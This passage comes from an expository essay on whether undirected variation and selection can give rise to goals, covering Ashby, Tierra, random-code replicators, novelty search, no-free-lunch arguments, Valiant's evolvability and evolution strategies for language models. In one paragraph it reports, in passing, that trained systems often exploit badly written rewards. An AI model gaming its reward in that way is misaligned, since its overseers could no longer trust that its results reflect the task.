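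Nobody scored the digits or specified that zeros should take over. If someone overwrites half the stores with sevens, the zeros take over again, so the system passes the behavioural test. But the rule entirely determines which digit, if any, takes over, so whoever chose multiplication determined the outcome, even without foreseeing it. If the machine instead added the two digits, taking them from different stores in a fixed order, every arrangement would have exactly one predecessor. The number of possible arrangements would then never shrink, and no digit would take over.

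The addition machine is also an exception to Ashby's premise, because it never settles. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who admires Ashby, makes the same criticism in his notes *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. Some chaotic mechanical systems pass through nearly all their possible states and never reach equilibrium. Shalizi thinks Ashby's idea has merit but his results need restating in terms of attractors, the sets of states towards which a system tends. Attractors can be cycles as well as resting points.

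A more damaging objection is that a rock lying on the ground is also in equilibrium. If reaching equilibrium is selection, and selection can make something goal-directed, the rock seems to have the goal of lying where it is. The behavioural test rules out a rock on level ground, because it doesn't return when pushed a metre to the left. But a rock at the bottom of a bowl does return when pushed, and so does Ashby's pendulum, so both pass the test. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, contrasts a pendulum coming to rest with a woodpecker hunting for grubs and treats it as obvious that only the woodpecker is goal-directed.

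On the minimal definition, the rock in the bowl must count as goal-directed. Because this definition requires no judge, it makes the third version of the claim, in which selection fixes what the goal is, almost trivially true. Any system that settles has fixed its own end state, and in most cases that state is no more interesting than the rock's. The thermostat differs from the rock because it uses a separate supply of energy to oppose deviations. The homeostat also replaces its own wiring when that opposition fails. Ashby's argument covers all three, but it does not explain why a system that behaves like the rock should ever come to behave like the homeostat.

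Ashby gave part of an answer in a summary from *Design for a Brain*, quoted by Shalizi, that ranks lasting forms by how resistant they are. Some are simply resistant. Forms that lead to more of the same form, which he called reproducing, are especially resistant. When disturbances differ from one generation to the next, the most resistant forms are learning organisms, which are born with a mechanism that lets them learn from their surroundings how to cope.

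In *Variations in Variation and Selection*, Mark Bickhard and the psychologist Donald Campbell distinguish "external" selection, which fits a system to stable features of its surroundings, from a process inside the system. They find the same ratchet of variation and retention in self-organisation and in autocatalysis, where a substance promotes its own formation.

### Survival without an observer

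Reproduction also settles what has to persist, which survival leaves open. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby considers a mouse escaping from a cat. The mouse has survived if it changes its posture or temperature, or even loses an ear, but not if it is in four pieces or has dissolved into the cat's blood as amino acids. To survive is to stay within a certain set of states, but an observer has to say which states count. Somebody interested only in the total mass of carbon would say that nothing was lost when the cat ate the mouse.

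A form that makes copies of itself needs no such observer. It spreads if its copies come to outnumber those of its rivals, whether or not anyone is counting. In the same book, Ashby argued that a large system with many similar parts is unstable without a property whose occurrence at one point makes it more likely at another. Like a pencil balanced on its tip, the system can't stay as it is once disturbed, because a single occurrence is enough to start the spread. Ashby concluded that a lifeless earth was close to equilibrium but could not stay there for ever, because some combinations of carbon and other elements copy themselves.

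Computer memory also consists of many similar parts, and experimenters have used it to test both halves of this idea. Some started with a program that already copied itself and observed how it changed under selection, while others started with only random code.

### Tierra and its parasites

The ecologist Thomas Ray took the first course in Tierra, which he described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). He wrote a program of eighty instructions that measured its own length, reserved that much memory, and copied itself there. He put it alone in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Each program received a share of the processor's time. Random errors altered some instructions as programs copied them and flipped occasional bits elsewhere in memory. When the memory was nearly full, a routine Ray called the reaper removed programs, generally the oldest first, though a program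 that made errors moved up the queue.

Ray used no fitness function and, unlike the experimenters who used Avida, did not reward programs for performing tasks. A program left more descendants only if it copied itself more quickly or lasted longer.

Ray soon found programs of 45 instructions that had lost their copying code and reproduced by using a neighbour's. A Tierra program jumps to another piece of code by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern of instructions, and the search can continue into other programs. The short programs behaved as parasites, finding the pattern in a full-length program and running its copying code on themselves. They could not reproduce when Ray isolated them.

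Other programs then evolved that the parasites could not use. Some, which Ray called hyper-parasites, also exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code kept control and used the parasite's processor time to copy the hyper-parasite. Ray also found a program of only 22 instructions that copied itself without help. It needed 146 steps to make a copy, compared with 839 for his original program.

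Ray did not plan any of these programs, so Tierra is good evidence that selection can find unforeseen ways to reach a goal without anyone judging the results. It is much weaker evidence about where goals come from. Ray's first program already copied itself, and every successful descendant did too, either by its own method or by borrowing another program's code. Ray's choices also influenced the direction of change. If every program gets the same amount of processor time, short programs have an advantage because they have less to copy. Ray could remove this advantage by making the time proportional to length.

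A parasite meets the behavioural test to a small degree. It can find copying code at various distances and in different neighbours, and if one host disappears it may find another. But Ray had written the search into the machine's basic instructions, and selection only put it to a new use. The 22-instruction program meets the test even less well. If an error damages its copying loop, it cannot detect or repair the damage and usually fails. Other copies then take its place, so the population recovers from the disturbance without any individual program doing so.

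### Replicators from random code

In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google and elsewhere replaced the hand-written ancestor with a memory full of random data, made up of 131,072 strings of 64 bytes each. A few of the 256 possible byte values were instructions for moving along the string, changing a byte, copying a byte, and repeating a set of steps. The rest did nothing. At each step the computer picked two strings at random, joined them end to end, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and cut it in half again. It then returned both halves to the memory, whatever they contained. No rule scored the strings, and the system needed no reaper because the number of strings never changed.

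For a long time little seems to happen in such a run. Then a string appears that writes a copy of itself over its partner. When the computer cuts the pair, there are two copies, and each then meets another partner. Seventeen doublings are enough to fill the memory. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected the change by checking how far the memory could be compressed, since repeated code takes less space to describe than random bytes. The change occurred in about 40 per cent of runs within about 16,000 rounds, or roughly a billion encounters.

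This is close to what we would expect from Ashby's argument about lifeless states. The random memory is nearly an equilibrium, and one self-copying string is enough to end it. The group also found replicators when they turned off random mutation, so that the only changes came from strings rewriting each other. Agüera y Arcas develops this point in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), arguing that new abilities arise mainly when pieces of code that already work join together. The joining is still undirected, since the computer does not select pieces for what they would achieve together.

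The result depends on the programming language. Replicators also arose in variants of the language Forth and on simulations of two real processors from the 1970s. They did not arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is not positive. The group wrote a self-copying program in SUBLEQ, but it was much longer than the replicators that arose in other languages. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (2017), Nitash C G and colleagues had measured how rare self-copying programs are in Avida's language. They tested all 209 billion possible programs of eight instructions and found 914 that copied themselves, or about one in 230 million.

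An experimenter who picks a language with a byte-copying instruction therefore makes replication far more likely. But he does not set replication as a goal the way Samuel set winning, because the computer treats a replicator exactly like any other string. Of the experiments here, this is the clearest case of a process reaching an end that is in neither the starting code nor a scoring rule.

But the goal is more copies, and most of the replicators are poor examples of goal-seeking. A string that overwrites any partner with itself reaches the same result from many starting points, as a rubber stamp leaves the same mark on any sheet of paper, but it does not compare the copy with the original or correct errors. The experiment is good evidence that undirected change can produce persistent forms that multiply. It would support the second version of the claim, in which selection builds a goal-seeking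 mechanism, only if the replicators went on to sense something about their surroundings and act to change it.

### Rewarding whatever is new

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved neural networks to control a simulated wheeled robot in a maze. They kept a scoring rule, but it did not reward progress towards the exit. The robot had sensors for the distance to the walls and the direction of the exit. The obvious fitness function rewards the robot for ending its run close to the exit, but this can mislead selection in a maze with dead ends. If only a wall separates a dead end from the exit, robots that drive into the dead end score well, while those that take the longer route to the exit score badly until they have almost reached it.

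Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, rewards a robot for ending its run somewhere other robots have not. The program scores each robot by the average distance from its final position to the nearest final positions among the current population and an archive of earlier robots. Once many robots have ended in the blind alley, another one that ends there scores almost nothing.

In the harder of the two mazes, novelty search produced a robot that reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in three runs, and selecting parents at random succeeded in four. The mutations were undirected in all three cases, and only the selection differed.

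The result shows that a score for approaching the goal can be worse than no score, but not that the goal arose without human input. Lehman and Stanley wrote the novelty score, which is a fitness function in the sense used here, and they chose to have it reward new final positions. In a closed maze, robots that keep ending in new places will eventually end at the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep finding new positions by driving off into empty space, and novelty search did little better than the score for approaching the goal. They also stopped each run when a robot reached the exit, so they defined success even though they did not select for it.

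The winning robots did not have to be goal-directed either. Each had to reach the exit only once, from one starting place in one maze, so a fixed series of turns would have been enough. Moving the start and the exit would show whether a robot was steering by its exit sensors or repeating a route. By the same test, the novelty-seeking population is a better candidate for goal-directedness than any single robot, since it keeps moving away from wherever it has been, but Lehman and Stanley's formula sets its goal.

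### Designing the world instead of the goal

Recent proposals try to remove the judge from much more ambitious systems. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (Zare, 2026) proposes a theoretical framework in which small computing units vary blindly and compete for a limited supply of computational energy. Units that process their data efficiently persist, and the rest dissolve. Zare cites novelty search as evidence that evolution can do without objectives. He compares the units to a river, which does not cheat the terrain it flows through, and argues that they could not exploit a badly written reward, as trained systems often do, because there would be no reward.

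Zare concedes that the energy equation is a designed selection criterion, though one that measures whether a unit can keep going rather than whether it meets a human wish. That difference is real, and Tierra shows that a world of this kind can work. But it moves the problem Wiener raised to the choice of energy equation. Since nobody has set the units a goal, they have none to cheat, but nobody can count on them to pursue one either. Zare wants his world to produce reasoning and curiosity, so he has to choose an equation under which these help a unit keep going. If some less demanding habit helps more, selection will favour that habit instead. Ray's programs were selected by a rule almost as simple as Zare's, and some of them prospered by discarding half their code and using their neighbours'.

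## What structure blind variation needs

Selection can keep only the variants that turn up, whether or not there is a judge. How often blind changes produce useful variants depends on how a small change to a variant affects its success. For example, blind changes often produce useful variants when Dawkins's phrase is scored letter by letter, but almost never when it is scored by whole words.

### No search works everywhere

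Suppose the screw on the bath's thermostat has four positions in a row, and each position either steadies the temperature (1) or lets it swing (0). Someone has found that position 2 fails and position 3 works, and wants to find another that works. A climber continues past the better position and tries 4, while a contrarian continues past the worse one and tries 1. Positions 1 and 4 could each work or fail, so four kinds of screw are consistent with the results so far.

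| Positions 1 to 4 | Climber tries 4 | Contrarian tries 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 0 | fails | fails |
| 0 0 1 1 | works | fails |
| 1 0 1 0 | fails | works |
| 1 0 1 1 | works | works |

Each rule succeeds with two of the four screws. If position 2 had worked and 3 had failed, the table would be mirrored. If both had given the same result, neither rule would have a basis for choosing. Over all sixteen possible screws, the climber therefore does no better than the contrarian or a coin toss.

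Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that this holds for any finite search. Let f be a fitness function, m the number of different points tried, and d a particular sequence of scores. For any two search methods a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where each sum runs over every possible f. Averaged over all fitness functions, every method has the same chance of producing any given sequence of scores. Climbing hills is no better than descending them, and a method that beats random search on some problems must do worse than random search on the rest. The theorem covers evolutionary algorithms, and it flatters them slightly because it ignores the time they waste on points they have already tried.

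The climber wins with the screw 0011, whose working positions are side by side, and the contrarian wins with 1010, whose working positions alternate. If most real screws are like 0011, climbing is the better policy. Wolpert and Macready accepted that nobody faces all possible problems equally often, but added that structure alone does not favour any particular method, because the method has to be "aligned" with that structure.

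### Does success imply a designer?

The mathematician and philosopher William Dembski and the electrical engineer Robert Marks used this result to argue about where successful searches come from. Their 2009 paper, *Conservation of Information in Search*, proposed a measure of how much a search has been helped. If a random search succeeds with probability p and the actual search with probability q, the "active information" is log₂(q/p) bits.

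Their example is a lock with five wheels numbered 0 to 9. Eight different tries open it with probability 8 in 100,000. Someone who knows that all five digits are even has only 3,125 combinations to try, so the probability rises to 8 in 3,125. This is 32 times as high, so the hint is worth five bits. A false hint is worse than none, since a person who tries only odd digits will never open a lock whose digits are all even.

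This is sound as bookkeeping. Finding Dawkins's phrase at random is a problem of about 133 bits, and a program that is almost certain to find it has almost 133 bits of active information. Dawkins supplied them when he typed in the phrase. But Dembski and Marks claimed more generally that such information comes from the programmer's actions. In *The Search for a Search* they asked where the assistance for a successful search comes from. With Winston Ewert, they later argued that if one picks a search at random, the chance that it succeeds with probability q or more is at most p/q. For a search as good as the lock-opener's, this is 1 in 32. Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, applied the argument to living things and concluded that if natural selection finds good organisms, somebody must have chosen a search that suits the problem.

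The statistician Olle Häggström (2005) pointed out in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* that averaging over all fitness functions amounts to picking one at random, which is the same as drawing the fitness of every point independently. Similarly, rolling two dice so that all 36 outcomes are equally likely is the same as rolling each die fairly and independently. If fitness were assigned this way, a child with one new mutation would be no more likely to resemble its parents in fitness than a random string of DNA would.

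*Fitness surfaces and searches* (Felsenstein and English, 2015) gives a reason why real environments are not like this. Under ordinary physical laws, things far apart usually interact only weakly, so the effects of most changes stay limited and two improvements together are often better than either alone. This makes fitness surfaces much smoother than independent draws would, without anyone having to choose them. The paper also points out that the searches in Dembski's calculation include ones that ignore fitness or move towards lower fitness, so a process that moves to fitter neighbours at all is already very unusual among them.

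Real-world data show a similar pattern. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) reports that relevant datasets are highly compressible, whereas almost no data drawn uniformly at random can be compressed much. It also reports that neural networks favour simple patterns, and that GPT models do so even while their connections are still random.

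One reply to Dembski, a simulation by English, proves less than it seems to. On a surface where every fitness was an independent draw, a climber started from a random sequence of 1,000 DNA letters and always moved to the fittest of its 3,000 one-letter variants. It typically stopped at a sequence fitter than 99.98 per cent of all sequences. But it had examined 3,000 sequences at every step, and the no-free-lunch theorem implies that the same number of random draws would have done as well on average. In a passage that *Intelligent Design explained* (2006) quotes, English had similarly calculated that 916 random draws have a 99.99 per cent chance of finding a point in the best hundredth. A search can succeed without any structure if it needs only something fairly good, but not if it needs a rare mechanism, such as the EQU programs in Avida.

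According to *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015), Ewert conceded that weak long-range interactions in physics should make a fitness surface somewhat smoother and so supply some active information. He doubted that they supply enough to account for biology, but admitted that he had no proof and said that Felsenstein had not demonstrated the opposite either.

For machines, we can settle the question case by case because we can inspect the code. Lenski and colleagues chose the intermediate rewards that made EQU reachable, so much of the help in that experiment came from people. But nobody had to arrange for a Khepera robot to end up in nearly the same place with one wheel turning slightly slower. Dembski and Marks were right that a search must match its problem to succeed, but they did not show that only a designer can provide that match.

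### Small changes, mostly small effects

In 1964, Ingo Rechenberg, an engineer in Berlin, tested a blind search in a wind tunnel, using a plate made of six strips joined by five hinges. Each hinge had 51 settings, which gave about 345 million possible shapes. Rechenberg changed the hinges at random, making small changes more often than large ones, and kept a new shape if it had less drag. The plate started as a zigzag and was almost flat within a few hundred trials.

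Engineers already knew that a flat plate has the least drag, so the result was a check on the method. The method worked because turning one hinge by two degrees barely changes the plate's drag. Rechenberg called this requirement strong causality, meaning that similar causes have similar effects. If a slight turn of a hinge could change the drag by any amount, a few hundred trials would have been no better than picking shapes at random.

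The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher had worked out in 1930 how the size of a change affects its chance of being useful. Suppose that n traits affect fitness and that an organism lies at distance z from the best combination of them. When n is large, a random change of length r brings it closer with probability of about

1 − Φ(r√n / 2z),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. With a hundred traits and a distance of 1, a change of length 0.02 helps 46 per cent of the time. A change of 0.2 helps 16 per cent of the time, and one of 0.6 about once in 740 tries. A large random change is nearly always harmful because, with so many traits, most of it goes in irrelevant directions. But a tiny change achieves very little when it does help, so a blind search does best with steps in between. Rechenberg later proposed enlarging the steps if more than a fifth of them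 succeed and shrinking them if fewer do.

Fisher's model has only one peak. Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, devised the NK model in the 1980s to study surfaces with many peaks. An organism has N genes, each with two forms. Each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own form and the forms of K other genes. A computer draws a random contribution for every combination of these K + 1 forms, and the organism's fitness is the average of the N contributions.

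If K is 0, each gene has a better form whatever the others are, so the surface has a single peak and small steps always lead to it. If K is N − 1, changing one gene redraws every contribution, and the fitness of each organism is unrelated to that of its neighbours. This is close to the no-free-lunch average. An organism is then a local peak if it is the fittest of a group of N + 1, consisting of itself and its N one-gene neighbours. The chance of that is 1/(N + 1), so the expected number of local peaks is

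2^N / (N + 1).

A fully random surface has about 93 local peaks for ten genes and about 50,000 for twenty. An uphill walk stops at one of them after a few steps. Kauffman found that the typical local peak on these surfaces falls towards average fitness as N grows, because so many conflicting requirements cannot all be satisfied. With small K, walks last longer and reach relatively high peaks.

Biologists have since measured parts of some real fitness surfaces. In 2006 Daniel Weinreich and colleagues studied five mutations in a bacterial gene that together raise resistance to an antibiotic about 100,000 times. The five can occur in 120 orders. In 102 of these, at least one step fails to increase resistance, which leaves 18 in which every step increases it. The surface is somewhere between smooth and fully random, and selection can cross it in only a small share of the possible orders.

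The NK model also shows that a designer of evolving machines can affect how rugged the surface is by choosing how many other parts each part depends on. The same task can therefore have a smooth surface for one construction and a rugged one for another.

### Old parts, separate modules and protected processes

If every useful step must be small, new abilities have to come from what is already there. The molecular biologist François Jacob made this argument in *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), where he compared natural selection to a tinkerer. Unlike an engineer, who plans a device and obtains materials made for it, a tinkerer uses whatever is lying about and often cannot say in advance what he will produce. One of Jacob's examples was the lung, which began in certain fish as an enlargement of the oesophagus.

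Biologists found support for him in the 1980s, when they discovered that several of the proteins that make the lens of the eye transparent are ordinary metabolic enzymes. One protein abundant in a duck's lens also helps to convert lactate elsewhere in the body. Machines show the same pattern, since most of the instructions needed for EQU were already needed for simpler operations.

Tinkering can also make parts depend on each other in ways that make later changes harder. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a low tone from a high one. It worked without the clock an engineer would normally have used to keep time. A few of the chip's cells had no wired path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. The circuit had come to depend on physical details of the silicon it evolved on, so it also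 did worse when he moved it to another part of the chip.

Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg described the opposite arrangement in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (1996). They asked why random changes seldom improve ordinary computer programs, even though mutations sometimes improve organisms. (The rarity of useful random changes is one reason some researchers now have language models propose changes to programs.) They argued that evolvability, the capacity to produce useful variants by undirected change, depends on how genes map onto traits. In a modular map, each gene mostly affects traits that serve the same function.

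Suppose a mutation improves an animal's jaw but also alters ten unrelated traits, each with an independent, even chance of getting worse. The chance that none of them gets worse is 1 in 1,024. A mutation that affects only the jaw avoids this risk. James Cheverud and colleagues found that the map from genes to traits is partly modular in the lower jaws of mice. Most of the gene regions they detected mainly affected either the part that holds the teeth or the part where the chewing muscles attach.

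In *The Plausibility of Life* (2005), the cell biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart argued that genes affect traits through core processes that animals share, such as those that build cells and carry signals, and that these processes have hardly changed for hundreds of millions of years. Mutations mostly alter when, where and how much these processes operate. If a mutation lengthens a leg bone, the animal doesn't need further mutations to lengthen the muscles, nerves and blood vessels. Muscle grows to fit the bone, nerves grow out in excess and survive where they find a target, and vessels grow towards tissue that is short of oxygen.

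Experiments on birds support part of this. Arhat Abzhanov and colleagues found that the developing beaks of Darwin's finches differ in the amount and timing of a few signalling proteins. When they raised the level of one of these proteins in chicken embryos, the whole beak grew deeper and broader, and its parts still fitted together.

The variation in Kirschner and Gerhart's account is still undirected, because a mutation that lengthens the leg is no more likely when long legs would help. The core processes change the proportion of mutations that leave a working animal. But this does not explain how the core processes arose, which Kirschner and Gerhart attributed to earlier selection.

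### Goals that change in a modular way

Modules save time, as Simon's watchmakers illustrate, but a designer usually has to supply them. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported in 2005 that selection could produce modules. They evolved circuits made of NAND gates, which perform the same operation as Avida's only logic instruction. Each circuit had four inputs, x, y, z and w. One goal was to output 1 if x differed from y *and* z differed from w. The other goal replaced "and" with "or".

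When Kashtan and Alon kept one goal throughout, the circuits that solved it usually had no clear division into parts. When they switched between the two goals every twenty generations, the circuits came to consist of three modules. One compared x with y, another compared z with w, and the third combined the results. After each switch, a few changes to the third module were enough for the population to solve the new goal within a few generations. Networks that had to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of a small artificial retina also became modular when the goal kept changing.

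In 2007 Kashtan, Elad Noor and Alon showed that changing goals could also reduce the total time to a solution, even though the circuits had to evolve to meet two goals. The speedup tended to be greater on harder problems. When the goal switched, a population stuck on a local fitness peak for one goal could end up on an uphill slope for the other. Switching between unrelated goals did not help as reliably.

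Kashtan and Alon designed two goals with the same subproblems, and the circuits' structure reflected that choice, even though the mutations were blind and nobody designed the modules. Real environments could have the same effect if they vary in a similar way. For instance, an animal always has to find food and avoid danger, but the kinds of food and danger change. The modules gradually disappeared when Kashtan and Alon went back to a fixed goal.

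Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found another way to evolve modular networks in 2013. They used a similar retina task with a fixed goal, but selected for fewer or shorter connections as well as for performance. The networks became modular and adapted faster to new goals. Connections in living nervous systems use material and energy, so this pressure exists without an experimenter switching the goals. In a computer, extra connections may use almost no resources, so somebody has to add the pressure.

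### What selection can reach in a reasonable time

These accounts describe features that help, but they do not specify which abilities selection can reach. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical answer. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treated an organism's mechanism as a function from conditions to responses. For every set of conditions x, there is a best response f(x), either +1 or −1. The current variant gives the response r(x), and D(x) is how often those conditions occur. The variant's performance is

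Perf = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x),

with the sum taken over all conditions. It is 1 if the variant always responds correctly, −1 if it never does, and 0 if it is right half the time. The four-bit vehicle is a small example. The string 0001 drives it the right way in three situations out of four, so if these are equally common its performance is 0.5.

Mutation offers a limited set of variants, and each is tested on a limited number of conditions. Selection uses only each variant's overall score, not the particular cases it got wrong. In Valiant's definition, a class of functions is evolvable if selection can come as close as desired to any function in the class, from any starting point, with resources that grow only polynomially. For a function of n variables, n² variants or generations would be acceptable, but 2^n would not. With fifty variables, n² is 2,500 and 2^n is about 10^15.

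Valiant proved that monotone conjunctions, such as "respond if x₁ and x₄ are both present", are evolvable when all conditions are equally common. Parity functions, such as "respond if an odd number of x₁ and x₄ are present", are not evolvable. The table gives the performance of three variants when the correct variables are x₁ and x₄.

| Variables the variant uses | Conjunction | Parity |
|---|---|---|
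| x₂ and x₃ | 0.25 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₄ | 1 | 1 |

With the conjunction, each correct swap of a variable raises the score, so selection can find the variables one at a time. With parity, a variant that has one of the two variables right does no better than one that has neither, because two different parity functions always agree on exactly half of all conditions, however similar their lists of variables are. Every wrong parity function therefore gets the same score, and only the correct one scores higher.

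Allowing variants other than parity functions doesn't help either. For any variant, the squares of its scores against all 2^n parity functions add up to 1. With fifty variables, it can therefore score more than 0.1 against at most a hundred of the 10^15 possible targets. For nearly all targets, every variant tested scores close to zero, so the scores give selection almost no information.

Parity is hard for selection because selection uses only the total score. A learner that can examine individual cases can find the right variables by solving simultaneous equations, with little more than n examples. Ashby's thermostat loop also obeys a parity rule, but blind search solves it easily because half of all its settings work. Parity becomes hard when a mechanism must itself compute it across many conditions, using one particular set of variables.

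In *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, Fidalgo and Ye (2025) simulated Valiant's process, testing each variant on a thousand random conditions. As the theory predicts, monotone conjunctions evolved and parity functions did not. Neutral mutations, which don't noticeably change the score, were essential for getting off flat parts of the surface. Success also depended strongly on which conditions were common.

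Fidalgo and Ye counted a performance above 0.95 as success, which can be too easy to reach when the target is a long conjunction. If a rule requires ten variables to be present at once, only one input in 1,024 satisfies it. A variant that never responds then scores 0.998 without having found any of the variables. An animal that never fled would also score highly if predators were equally rare, unless being eaten counted for more than other errors.

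Valiant suggested that evolution as a whole proceeds in stages, and that at each stage selection favours progress towards a target that the environment and the results of earlier stages have brought within reach. This gives Minsky's graded series of problems a mathematical form without requiring a teacher to arrange it. Valiant's account does not explain where a goal comes from, because it takes the best response f as given.

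### Direction from blind trials

Rechenberg's original method compared one offspring with its parent and kept the better. Modern evolution strategies combine many trials instead. The connection strengths of a model form a long list of numbers, θ. In each round, a computer draws N lists of random noise, ε₁ to ε_N, multiplies them by a small number σ, and adds each one to a separate copy of θ. It scores the resulting variants, which earn rewards R₁ to R_N, and then changes θ by

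Δθ = (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ, with Zᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/s.

Here α sets the step size, and μ and s are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in that round. Each variant moves θ in the direction of its own noise if it scored above average, and in the opposite direction if it scored below.

A model with two connections shows how this produces a direction. Let x and y be the changes to the connections, and let the reward be 10 + x − 2.5(x² + y²), so the unchanged parent scores 10. Suppose σ is 1 and the random draws give the four variants in the table.

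| Noise (x, y) | Reward | Z | Z × noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 6 | +1 | (+1, +1) |
| (+1, −1) | 6 | +1 | (+1, −1) |
| (−1, +1) | 4 | −1 | (+1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | 4 | −1 | (+1, +1) |

The average of the last column is (1, 0). The useful direction appears in all four rows, so it remains in the average, while the irrelevant one cancels out. If α is 0.1, the parent moves to (0.1, 0) and scores 10.075. This is an improvement, even though all four variants were worse than the original parent.

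The same thing happens in large language models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu and colleagues contrasted their results with those of MeZO, an earlier method that also perturbed all the connections. MeZO saved memory but performed no better than the methods it was compared with. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) examined how their approach could work with only thirty variants per round. They tuned a model with seven billion connections on small Sudoku puzzles and Countdown, an arithmetic game. In the early rounds, a good share of the variants beat the parent. Partway through training, that share fell to almost zero, but the parent kept improving.

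Their settings explain much of this. They used a σ of 0.001, an α of 0.0005 and thirty variants. Where the reward surface curves downwards, a random move loses an amount of reward that grows, on average, with the square of its length. The combined noise in the update is only about an eleventh as long as the noise in one variant, so it reduces the reward by about 1/120 as much. But in the ideal case, the update moves half as far in the useful direction as a typical variant does. The variants are too far from the parent to be good models, but their relative scores still indicate which direction improves the reward.

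Dailey and colleagues scored the same 300 random changes at different sizes and found that most of those that did relatively well when small also did so when large. Smaller changes produced more variants that beat the parent, but training progressed more slowly because tiny irregularities in the scores hid the useful differences. Following only the best of the thirty variants, with its change scaled down to the size of a normal update, worked less well than averaging.

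Evolution strategies fit this reference's terms imperfectly. The variation is undirected, but the computer discards all thirty variants and keeps a combination of their differences from the parent, weighted by score. This is a kind of selection among directions, in which the scores supply information that was not in the noise. Because the method needs only one overall score per variant, it can train abilities that are awkward to score one answer at a time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it to improve how well a model's statements about its own knowledge match the answers it gives.

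### What the pretrained model contributes

Averaging thirty trials cannot remove most of the noise from billions of connections. In a simplified model, Dailey and colleagues calculated that an update moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one. The pretrained model still improves because it can tolerate very large random changes in most directions without losing its abilities, and so it meets Rechenberg's condition.

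Starting from a pretrained model also makes the first scores informative. Thirty variants of a network with random connections would probably all get every Sudoku puzzle wrong. Their rewards would be equal, so the update would have no direction, as on the flat surfaces where Friedberg's machine failed. A model that already solves some of the puzzles produces variants that solve slightly more or slightly fewer, so their rewards differ.

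Blind perturbation can still start from random connections when the task gives partial credit. Dailey and colleagues trained a network of 60,000 random connections to recognise handwritten digits, using sixteen variants per round, and saw the same paradox. Language models are harder to train this way from scratch. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that pretraining them requires large populations, whereas the fine-tuning experiments it discusses used about a hundred different perturbations per update or fewer. Fine-tuning therefore needs fewer trials partly because gradient descent has already trained the model.

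## Variation guided by earlier learning

Evolution strategies start from a trained language model but change it with random noise. A language model can also propose changes, for example by reading a program, guessing which line is at fault and rewriting it. Such a guess is informed variation, because earlier learning has biased it towards useful changes. When that learning leads to a good variant, undirected change seems to deserve little of the credit. The American psychologist Donald Campbell thought it still deserved the credit, because any knowledge that guides a guess must have come from earlier blind trials.

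### Campbell's thesis

In his 1960 article *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes*, Campbell argued that every real gain in knowledge depends on blind variation and selective retention, whether a species, an animal or a scientist makes it.

Variation can be blind in Campbell's sense without being random. In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, Simonton quotes two of Campbell's criteria for a blind trial: it occurs independently of current conditions, and the correct trial is no more likely to come at one point in a series than at another. Campbell's third criterion was that a trial does not correct the one before. A radar beam that sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern is therefore blind, and so are the homeostat's switches.

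People correct their mistakes, and Campbell accepted that organisms have many such shortcuts. But he claimed that each one came from earlier blind variation and selection. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, a short statement of this thesis, defends it on grounds of simplicity. The knowledge that guides a search would otherwise need some other explanation, such as design by God.

Many of the shortcuts are internal tests, which Campbell called vicarious selectors, that reject a bad option before the environment does. For example, if an animal that lives on berries eats every one it finds, a poisonous berry is rejected only by killing the animal. Over many generations, natural selection can favour animals to which poisonous berries taste bitter, so that they reject a berry after one bite. An animal that can learn may remember that the bitter berries were red and reject red ones before biting.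 A person can decide, before leaving home, not to walk to a bush with red berries.

These selectors form what Principia Cybernetica Web calls a nested hierarchy. The test used by memory comes from taste, and the test used by taste evolved through the deaths of earlier animals. Each new level makes mistakes less harmful and quicker, but it also adds a source of error because it tests for a sign of danger or value rather than the danger or value itself. Saccharin, for example, tastes sweet but provides no energy, so it passes a test that natural selection favoured for finding food.

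*The Organization of Knowledge* (2022) objects that Campbell never explained what makes one thing a stand-in for another, and proposes that this depends on how the selector regulates behaviour and internal states. In the berry example, bitterness protects the animal only if it makes the animal spit the berry out. Campbell's history explains why such a connection lasted, but someone building the animal would still need to know how the connection worked.

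Campbell's sweeping thesis would be worthless if no evidence could count against it. In *Universal Selection Theory*, Gary Cziko treats it as testable, since researchers could look for knowledge or adaptation that arose without selection. He cites antibody production as a case where the evidence came to favour selection. Immunologists once widely believed that a germ acted as a mould on which the body shaped a matching antibody. They later found that the body makes an enormous variety of antibodies in advance, and the cells whose antibodies happen to bind to the germ then multiply.

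### Where good guesses come from

Scientists' guesses look much less blind than the variation that produces antibodies. Stein and Lipton (1989), in *Where Guesses Come From*, remark that an astronomer's new conjecture is usually about astronomical objects such as asteroids, not an unrelated subject. They still defend Campbell, in two steps.

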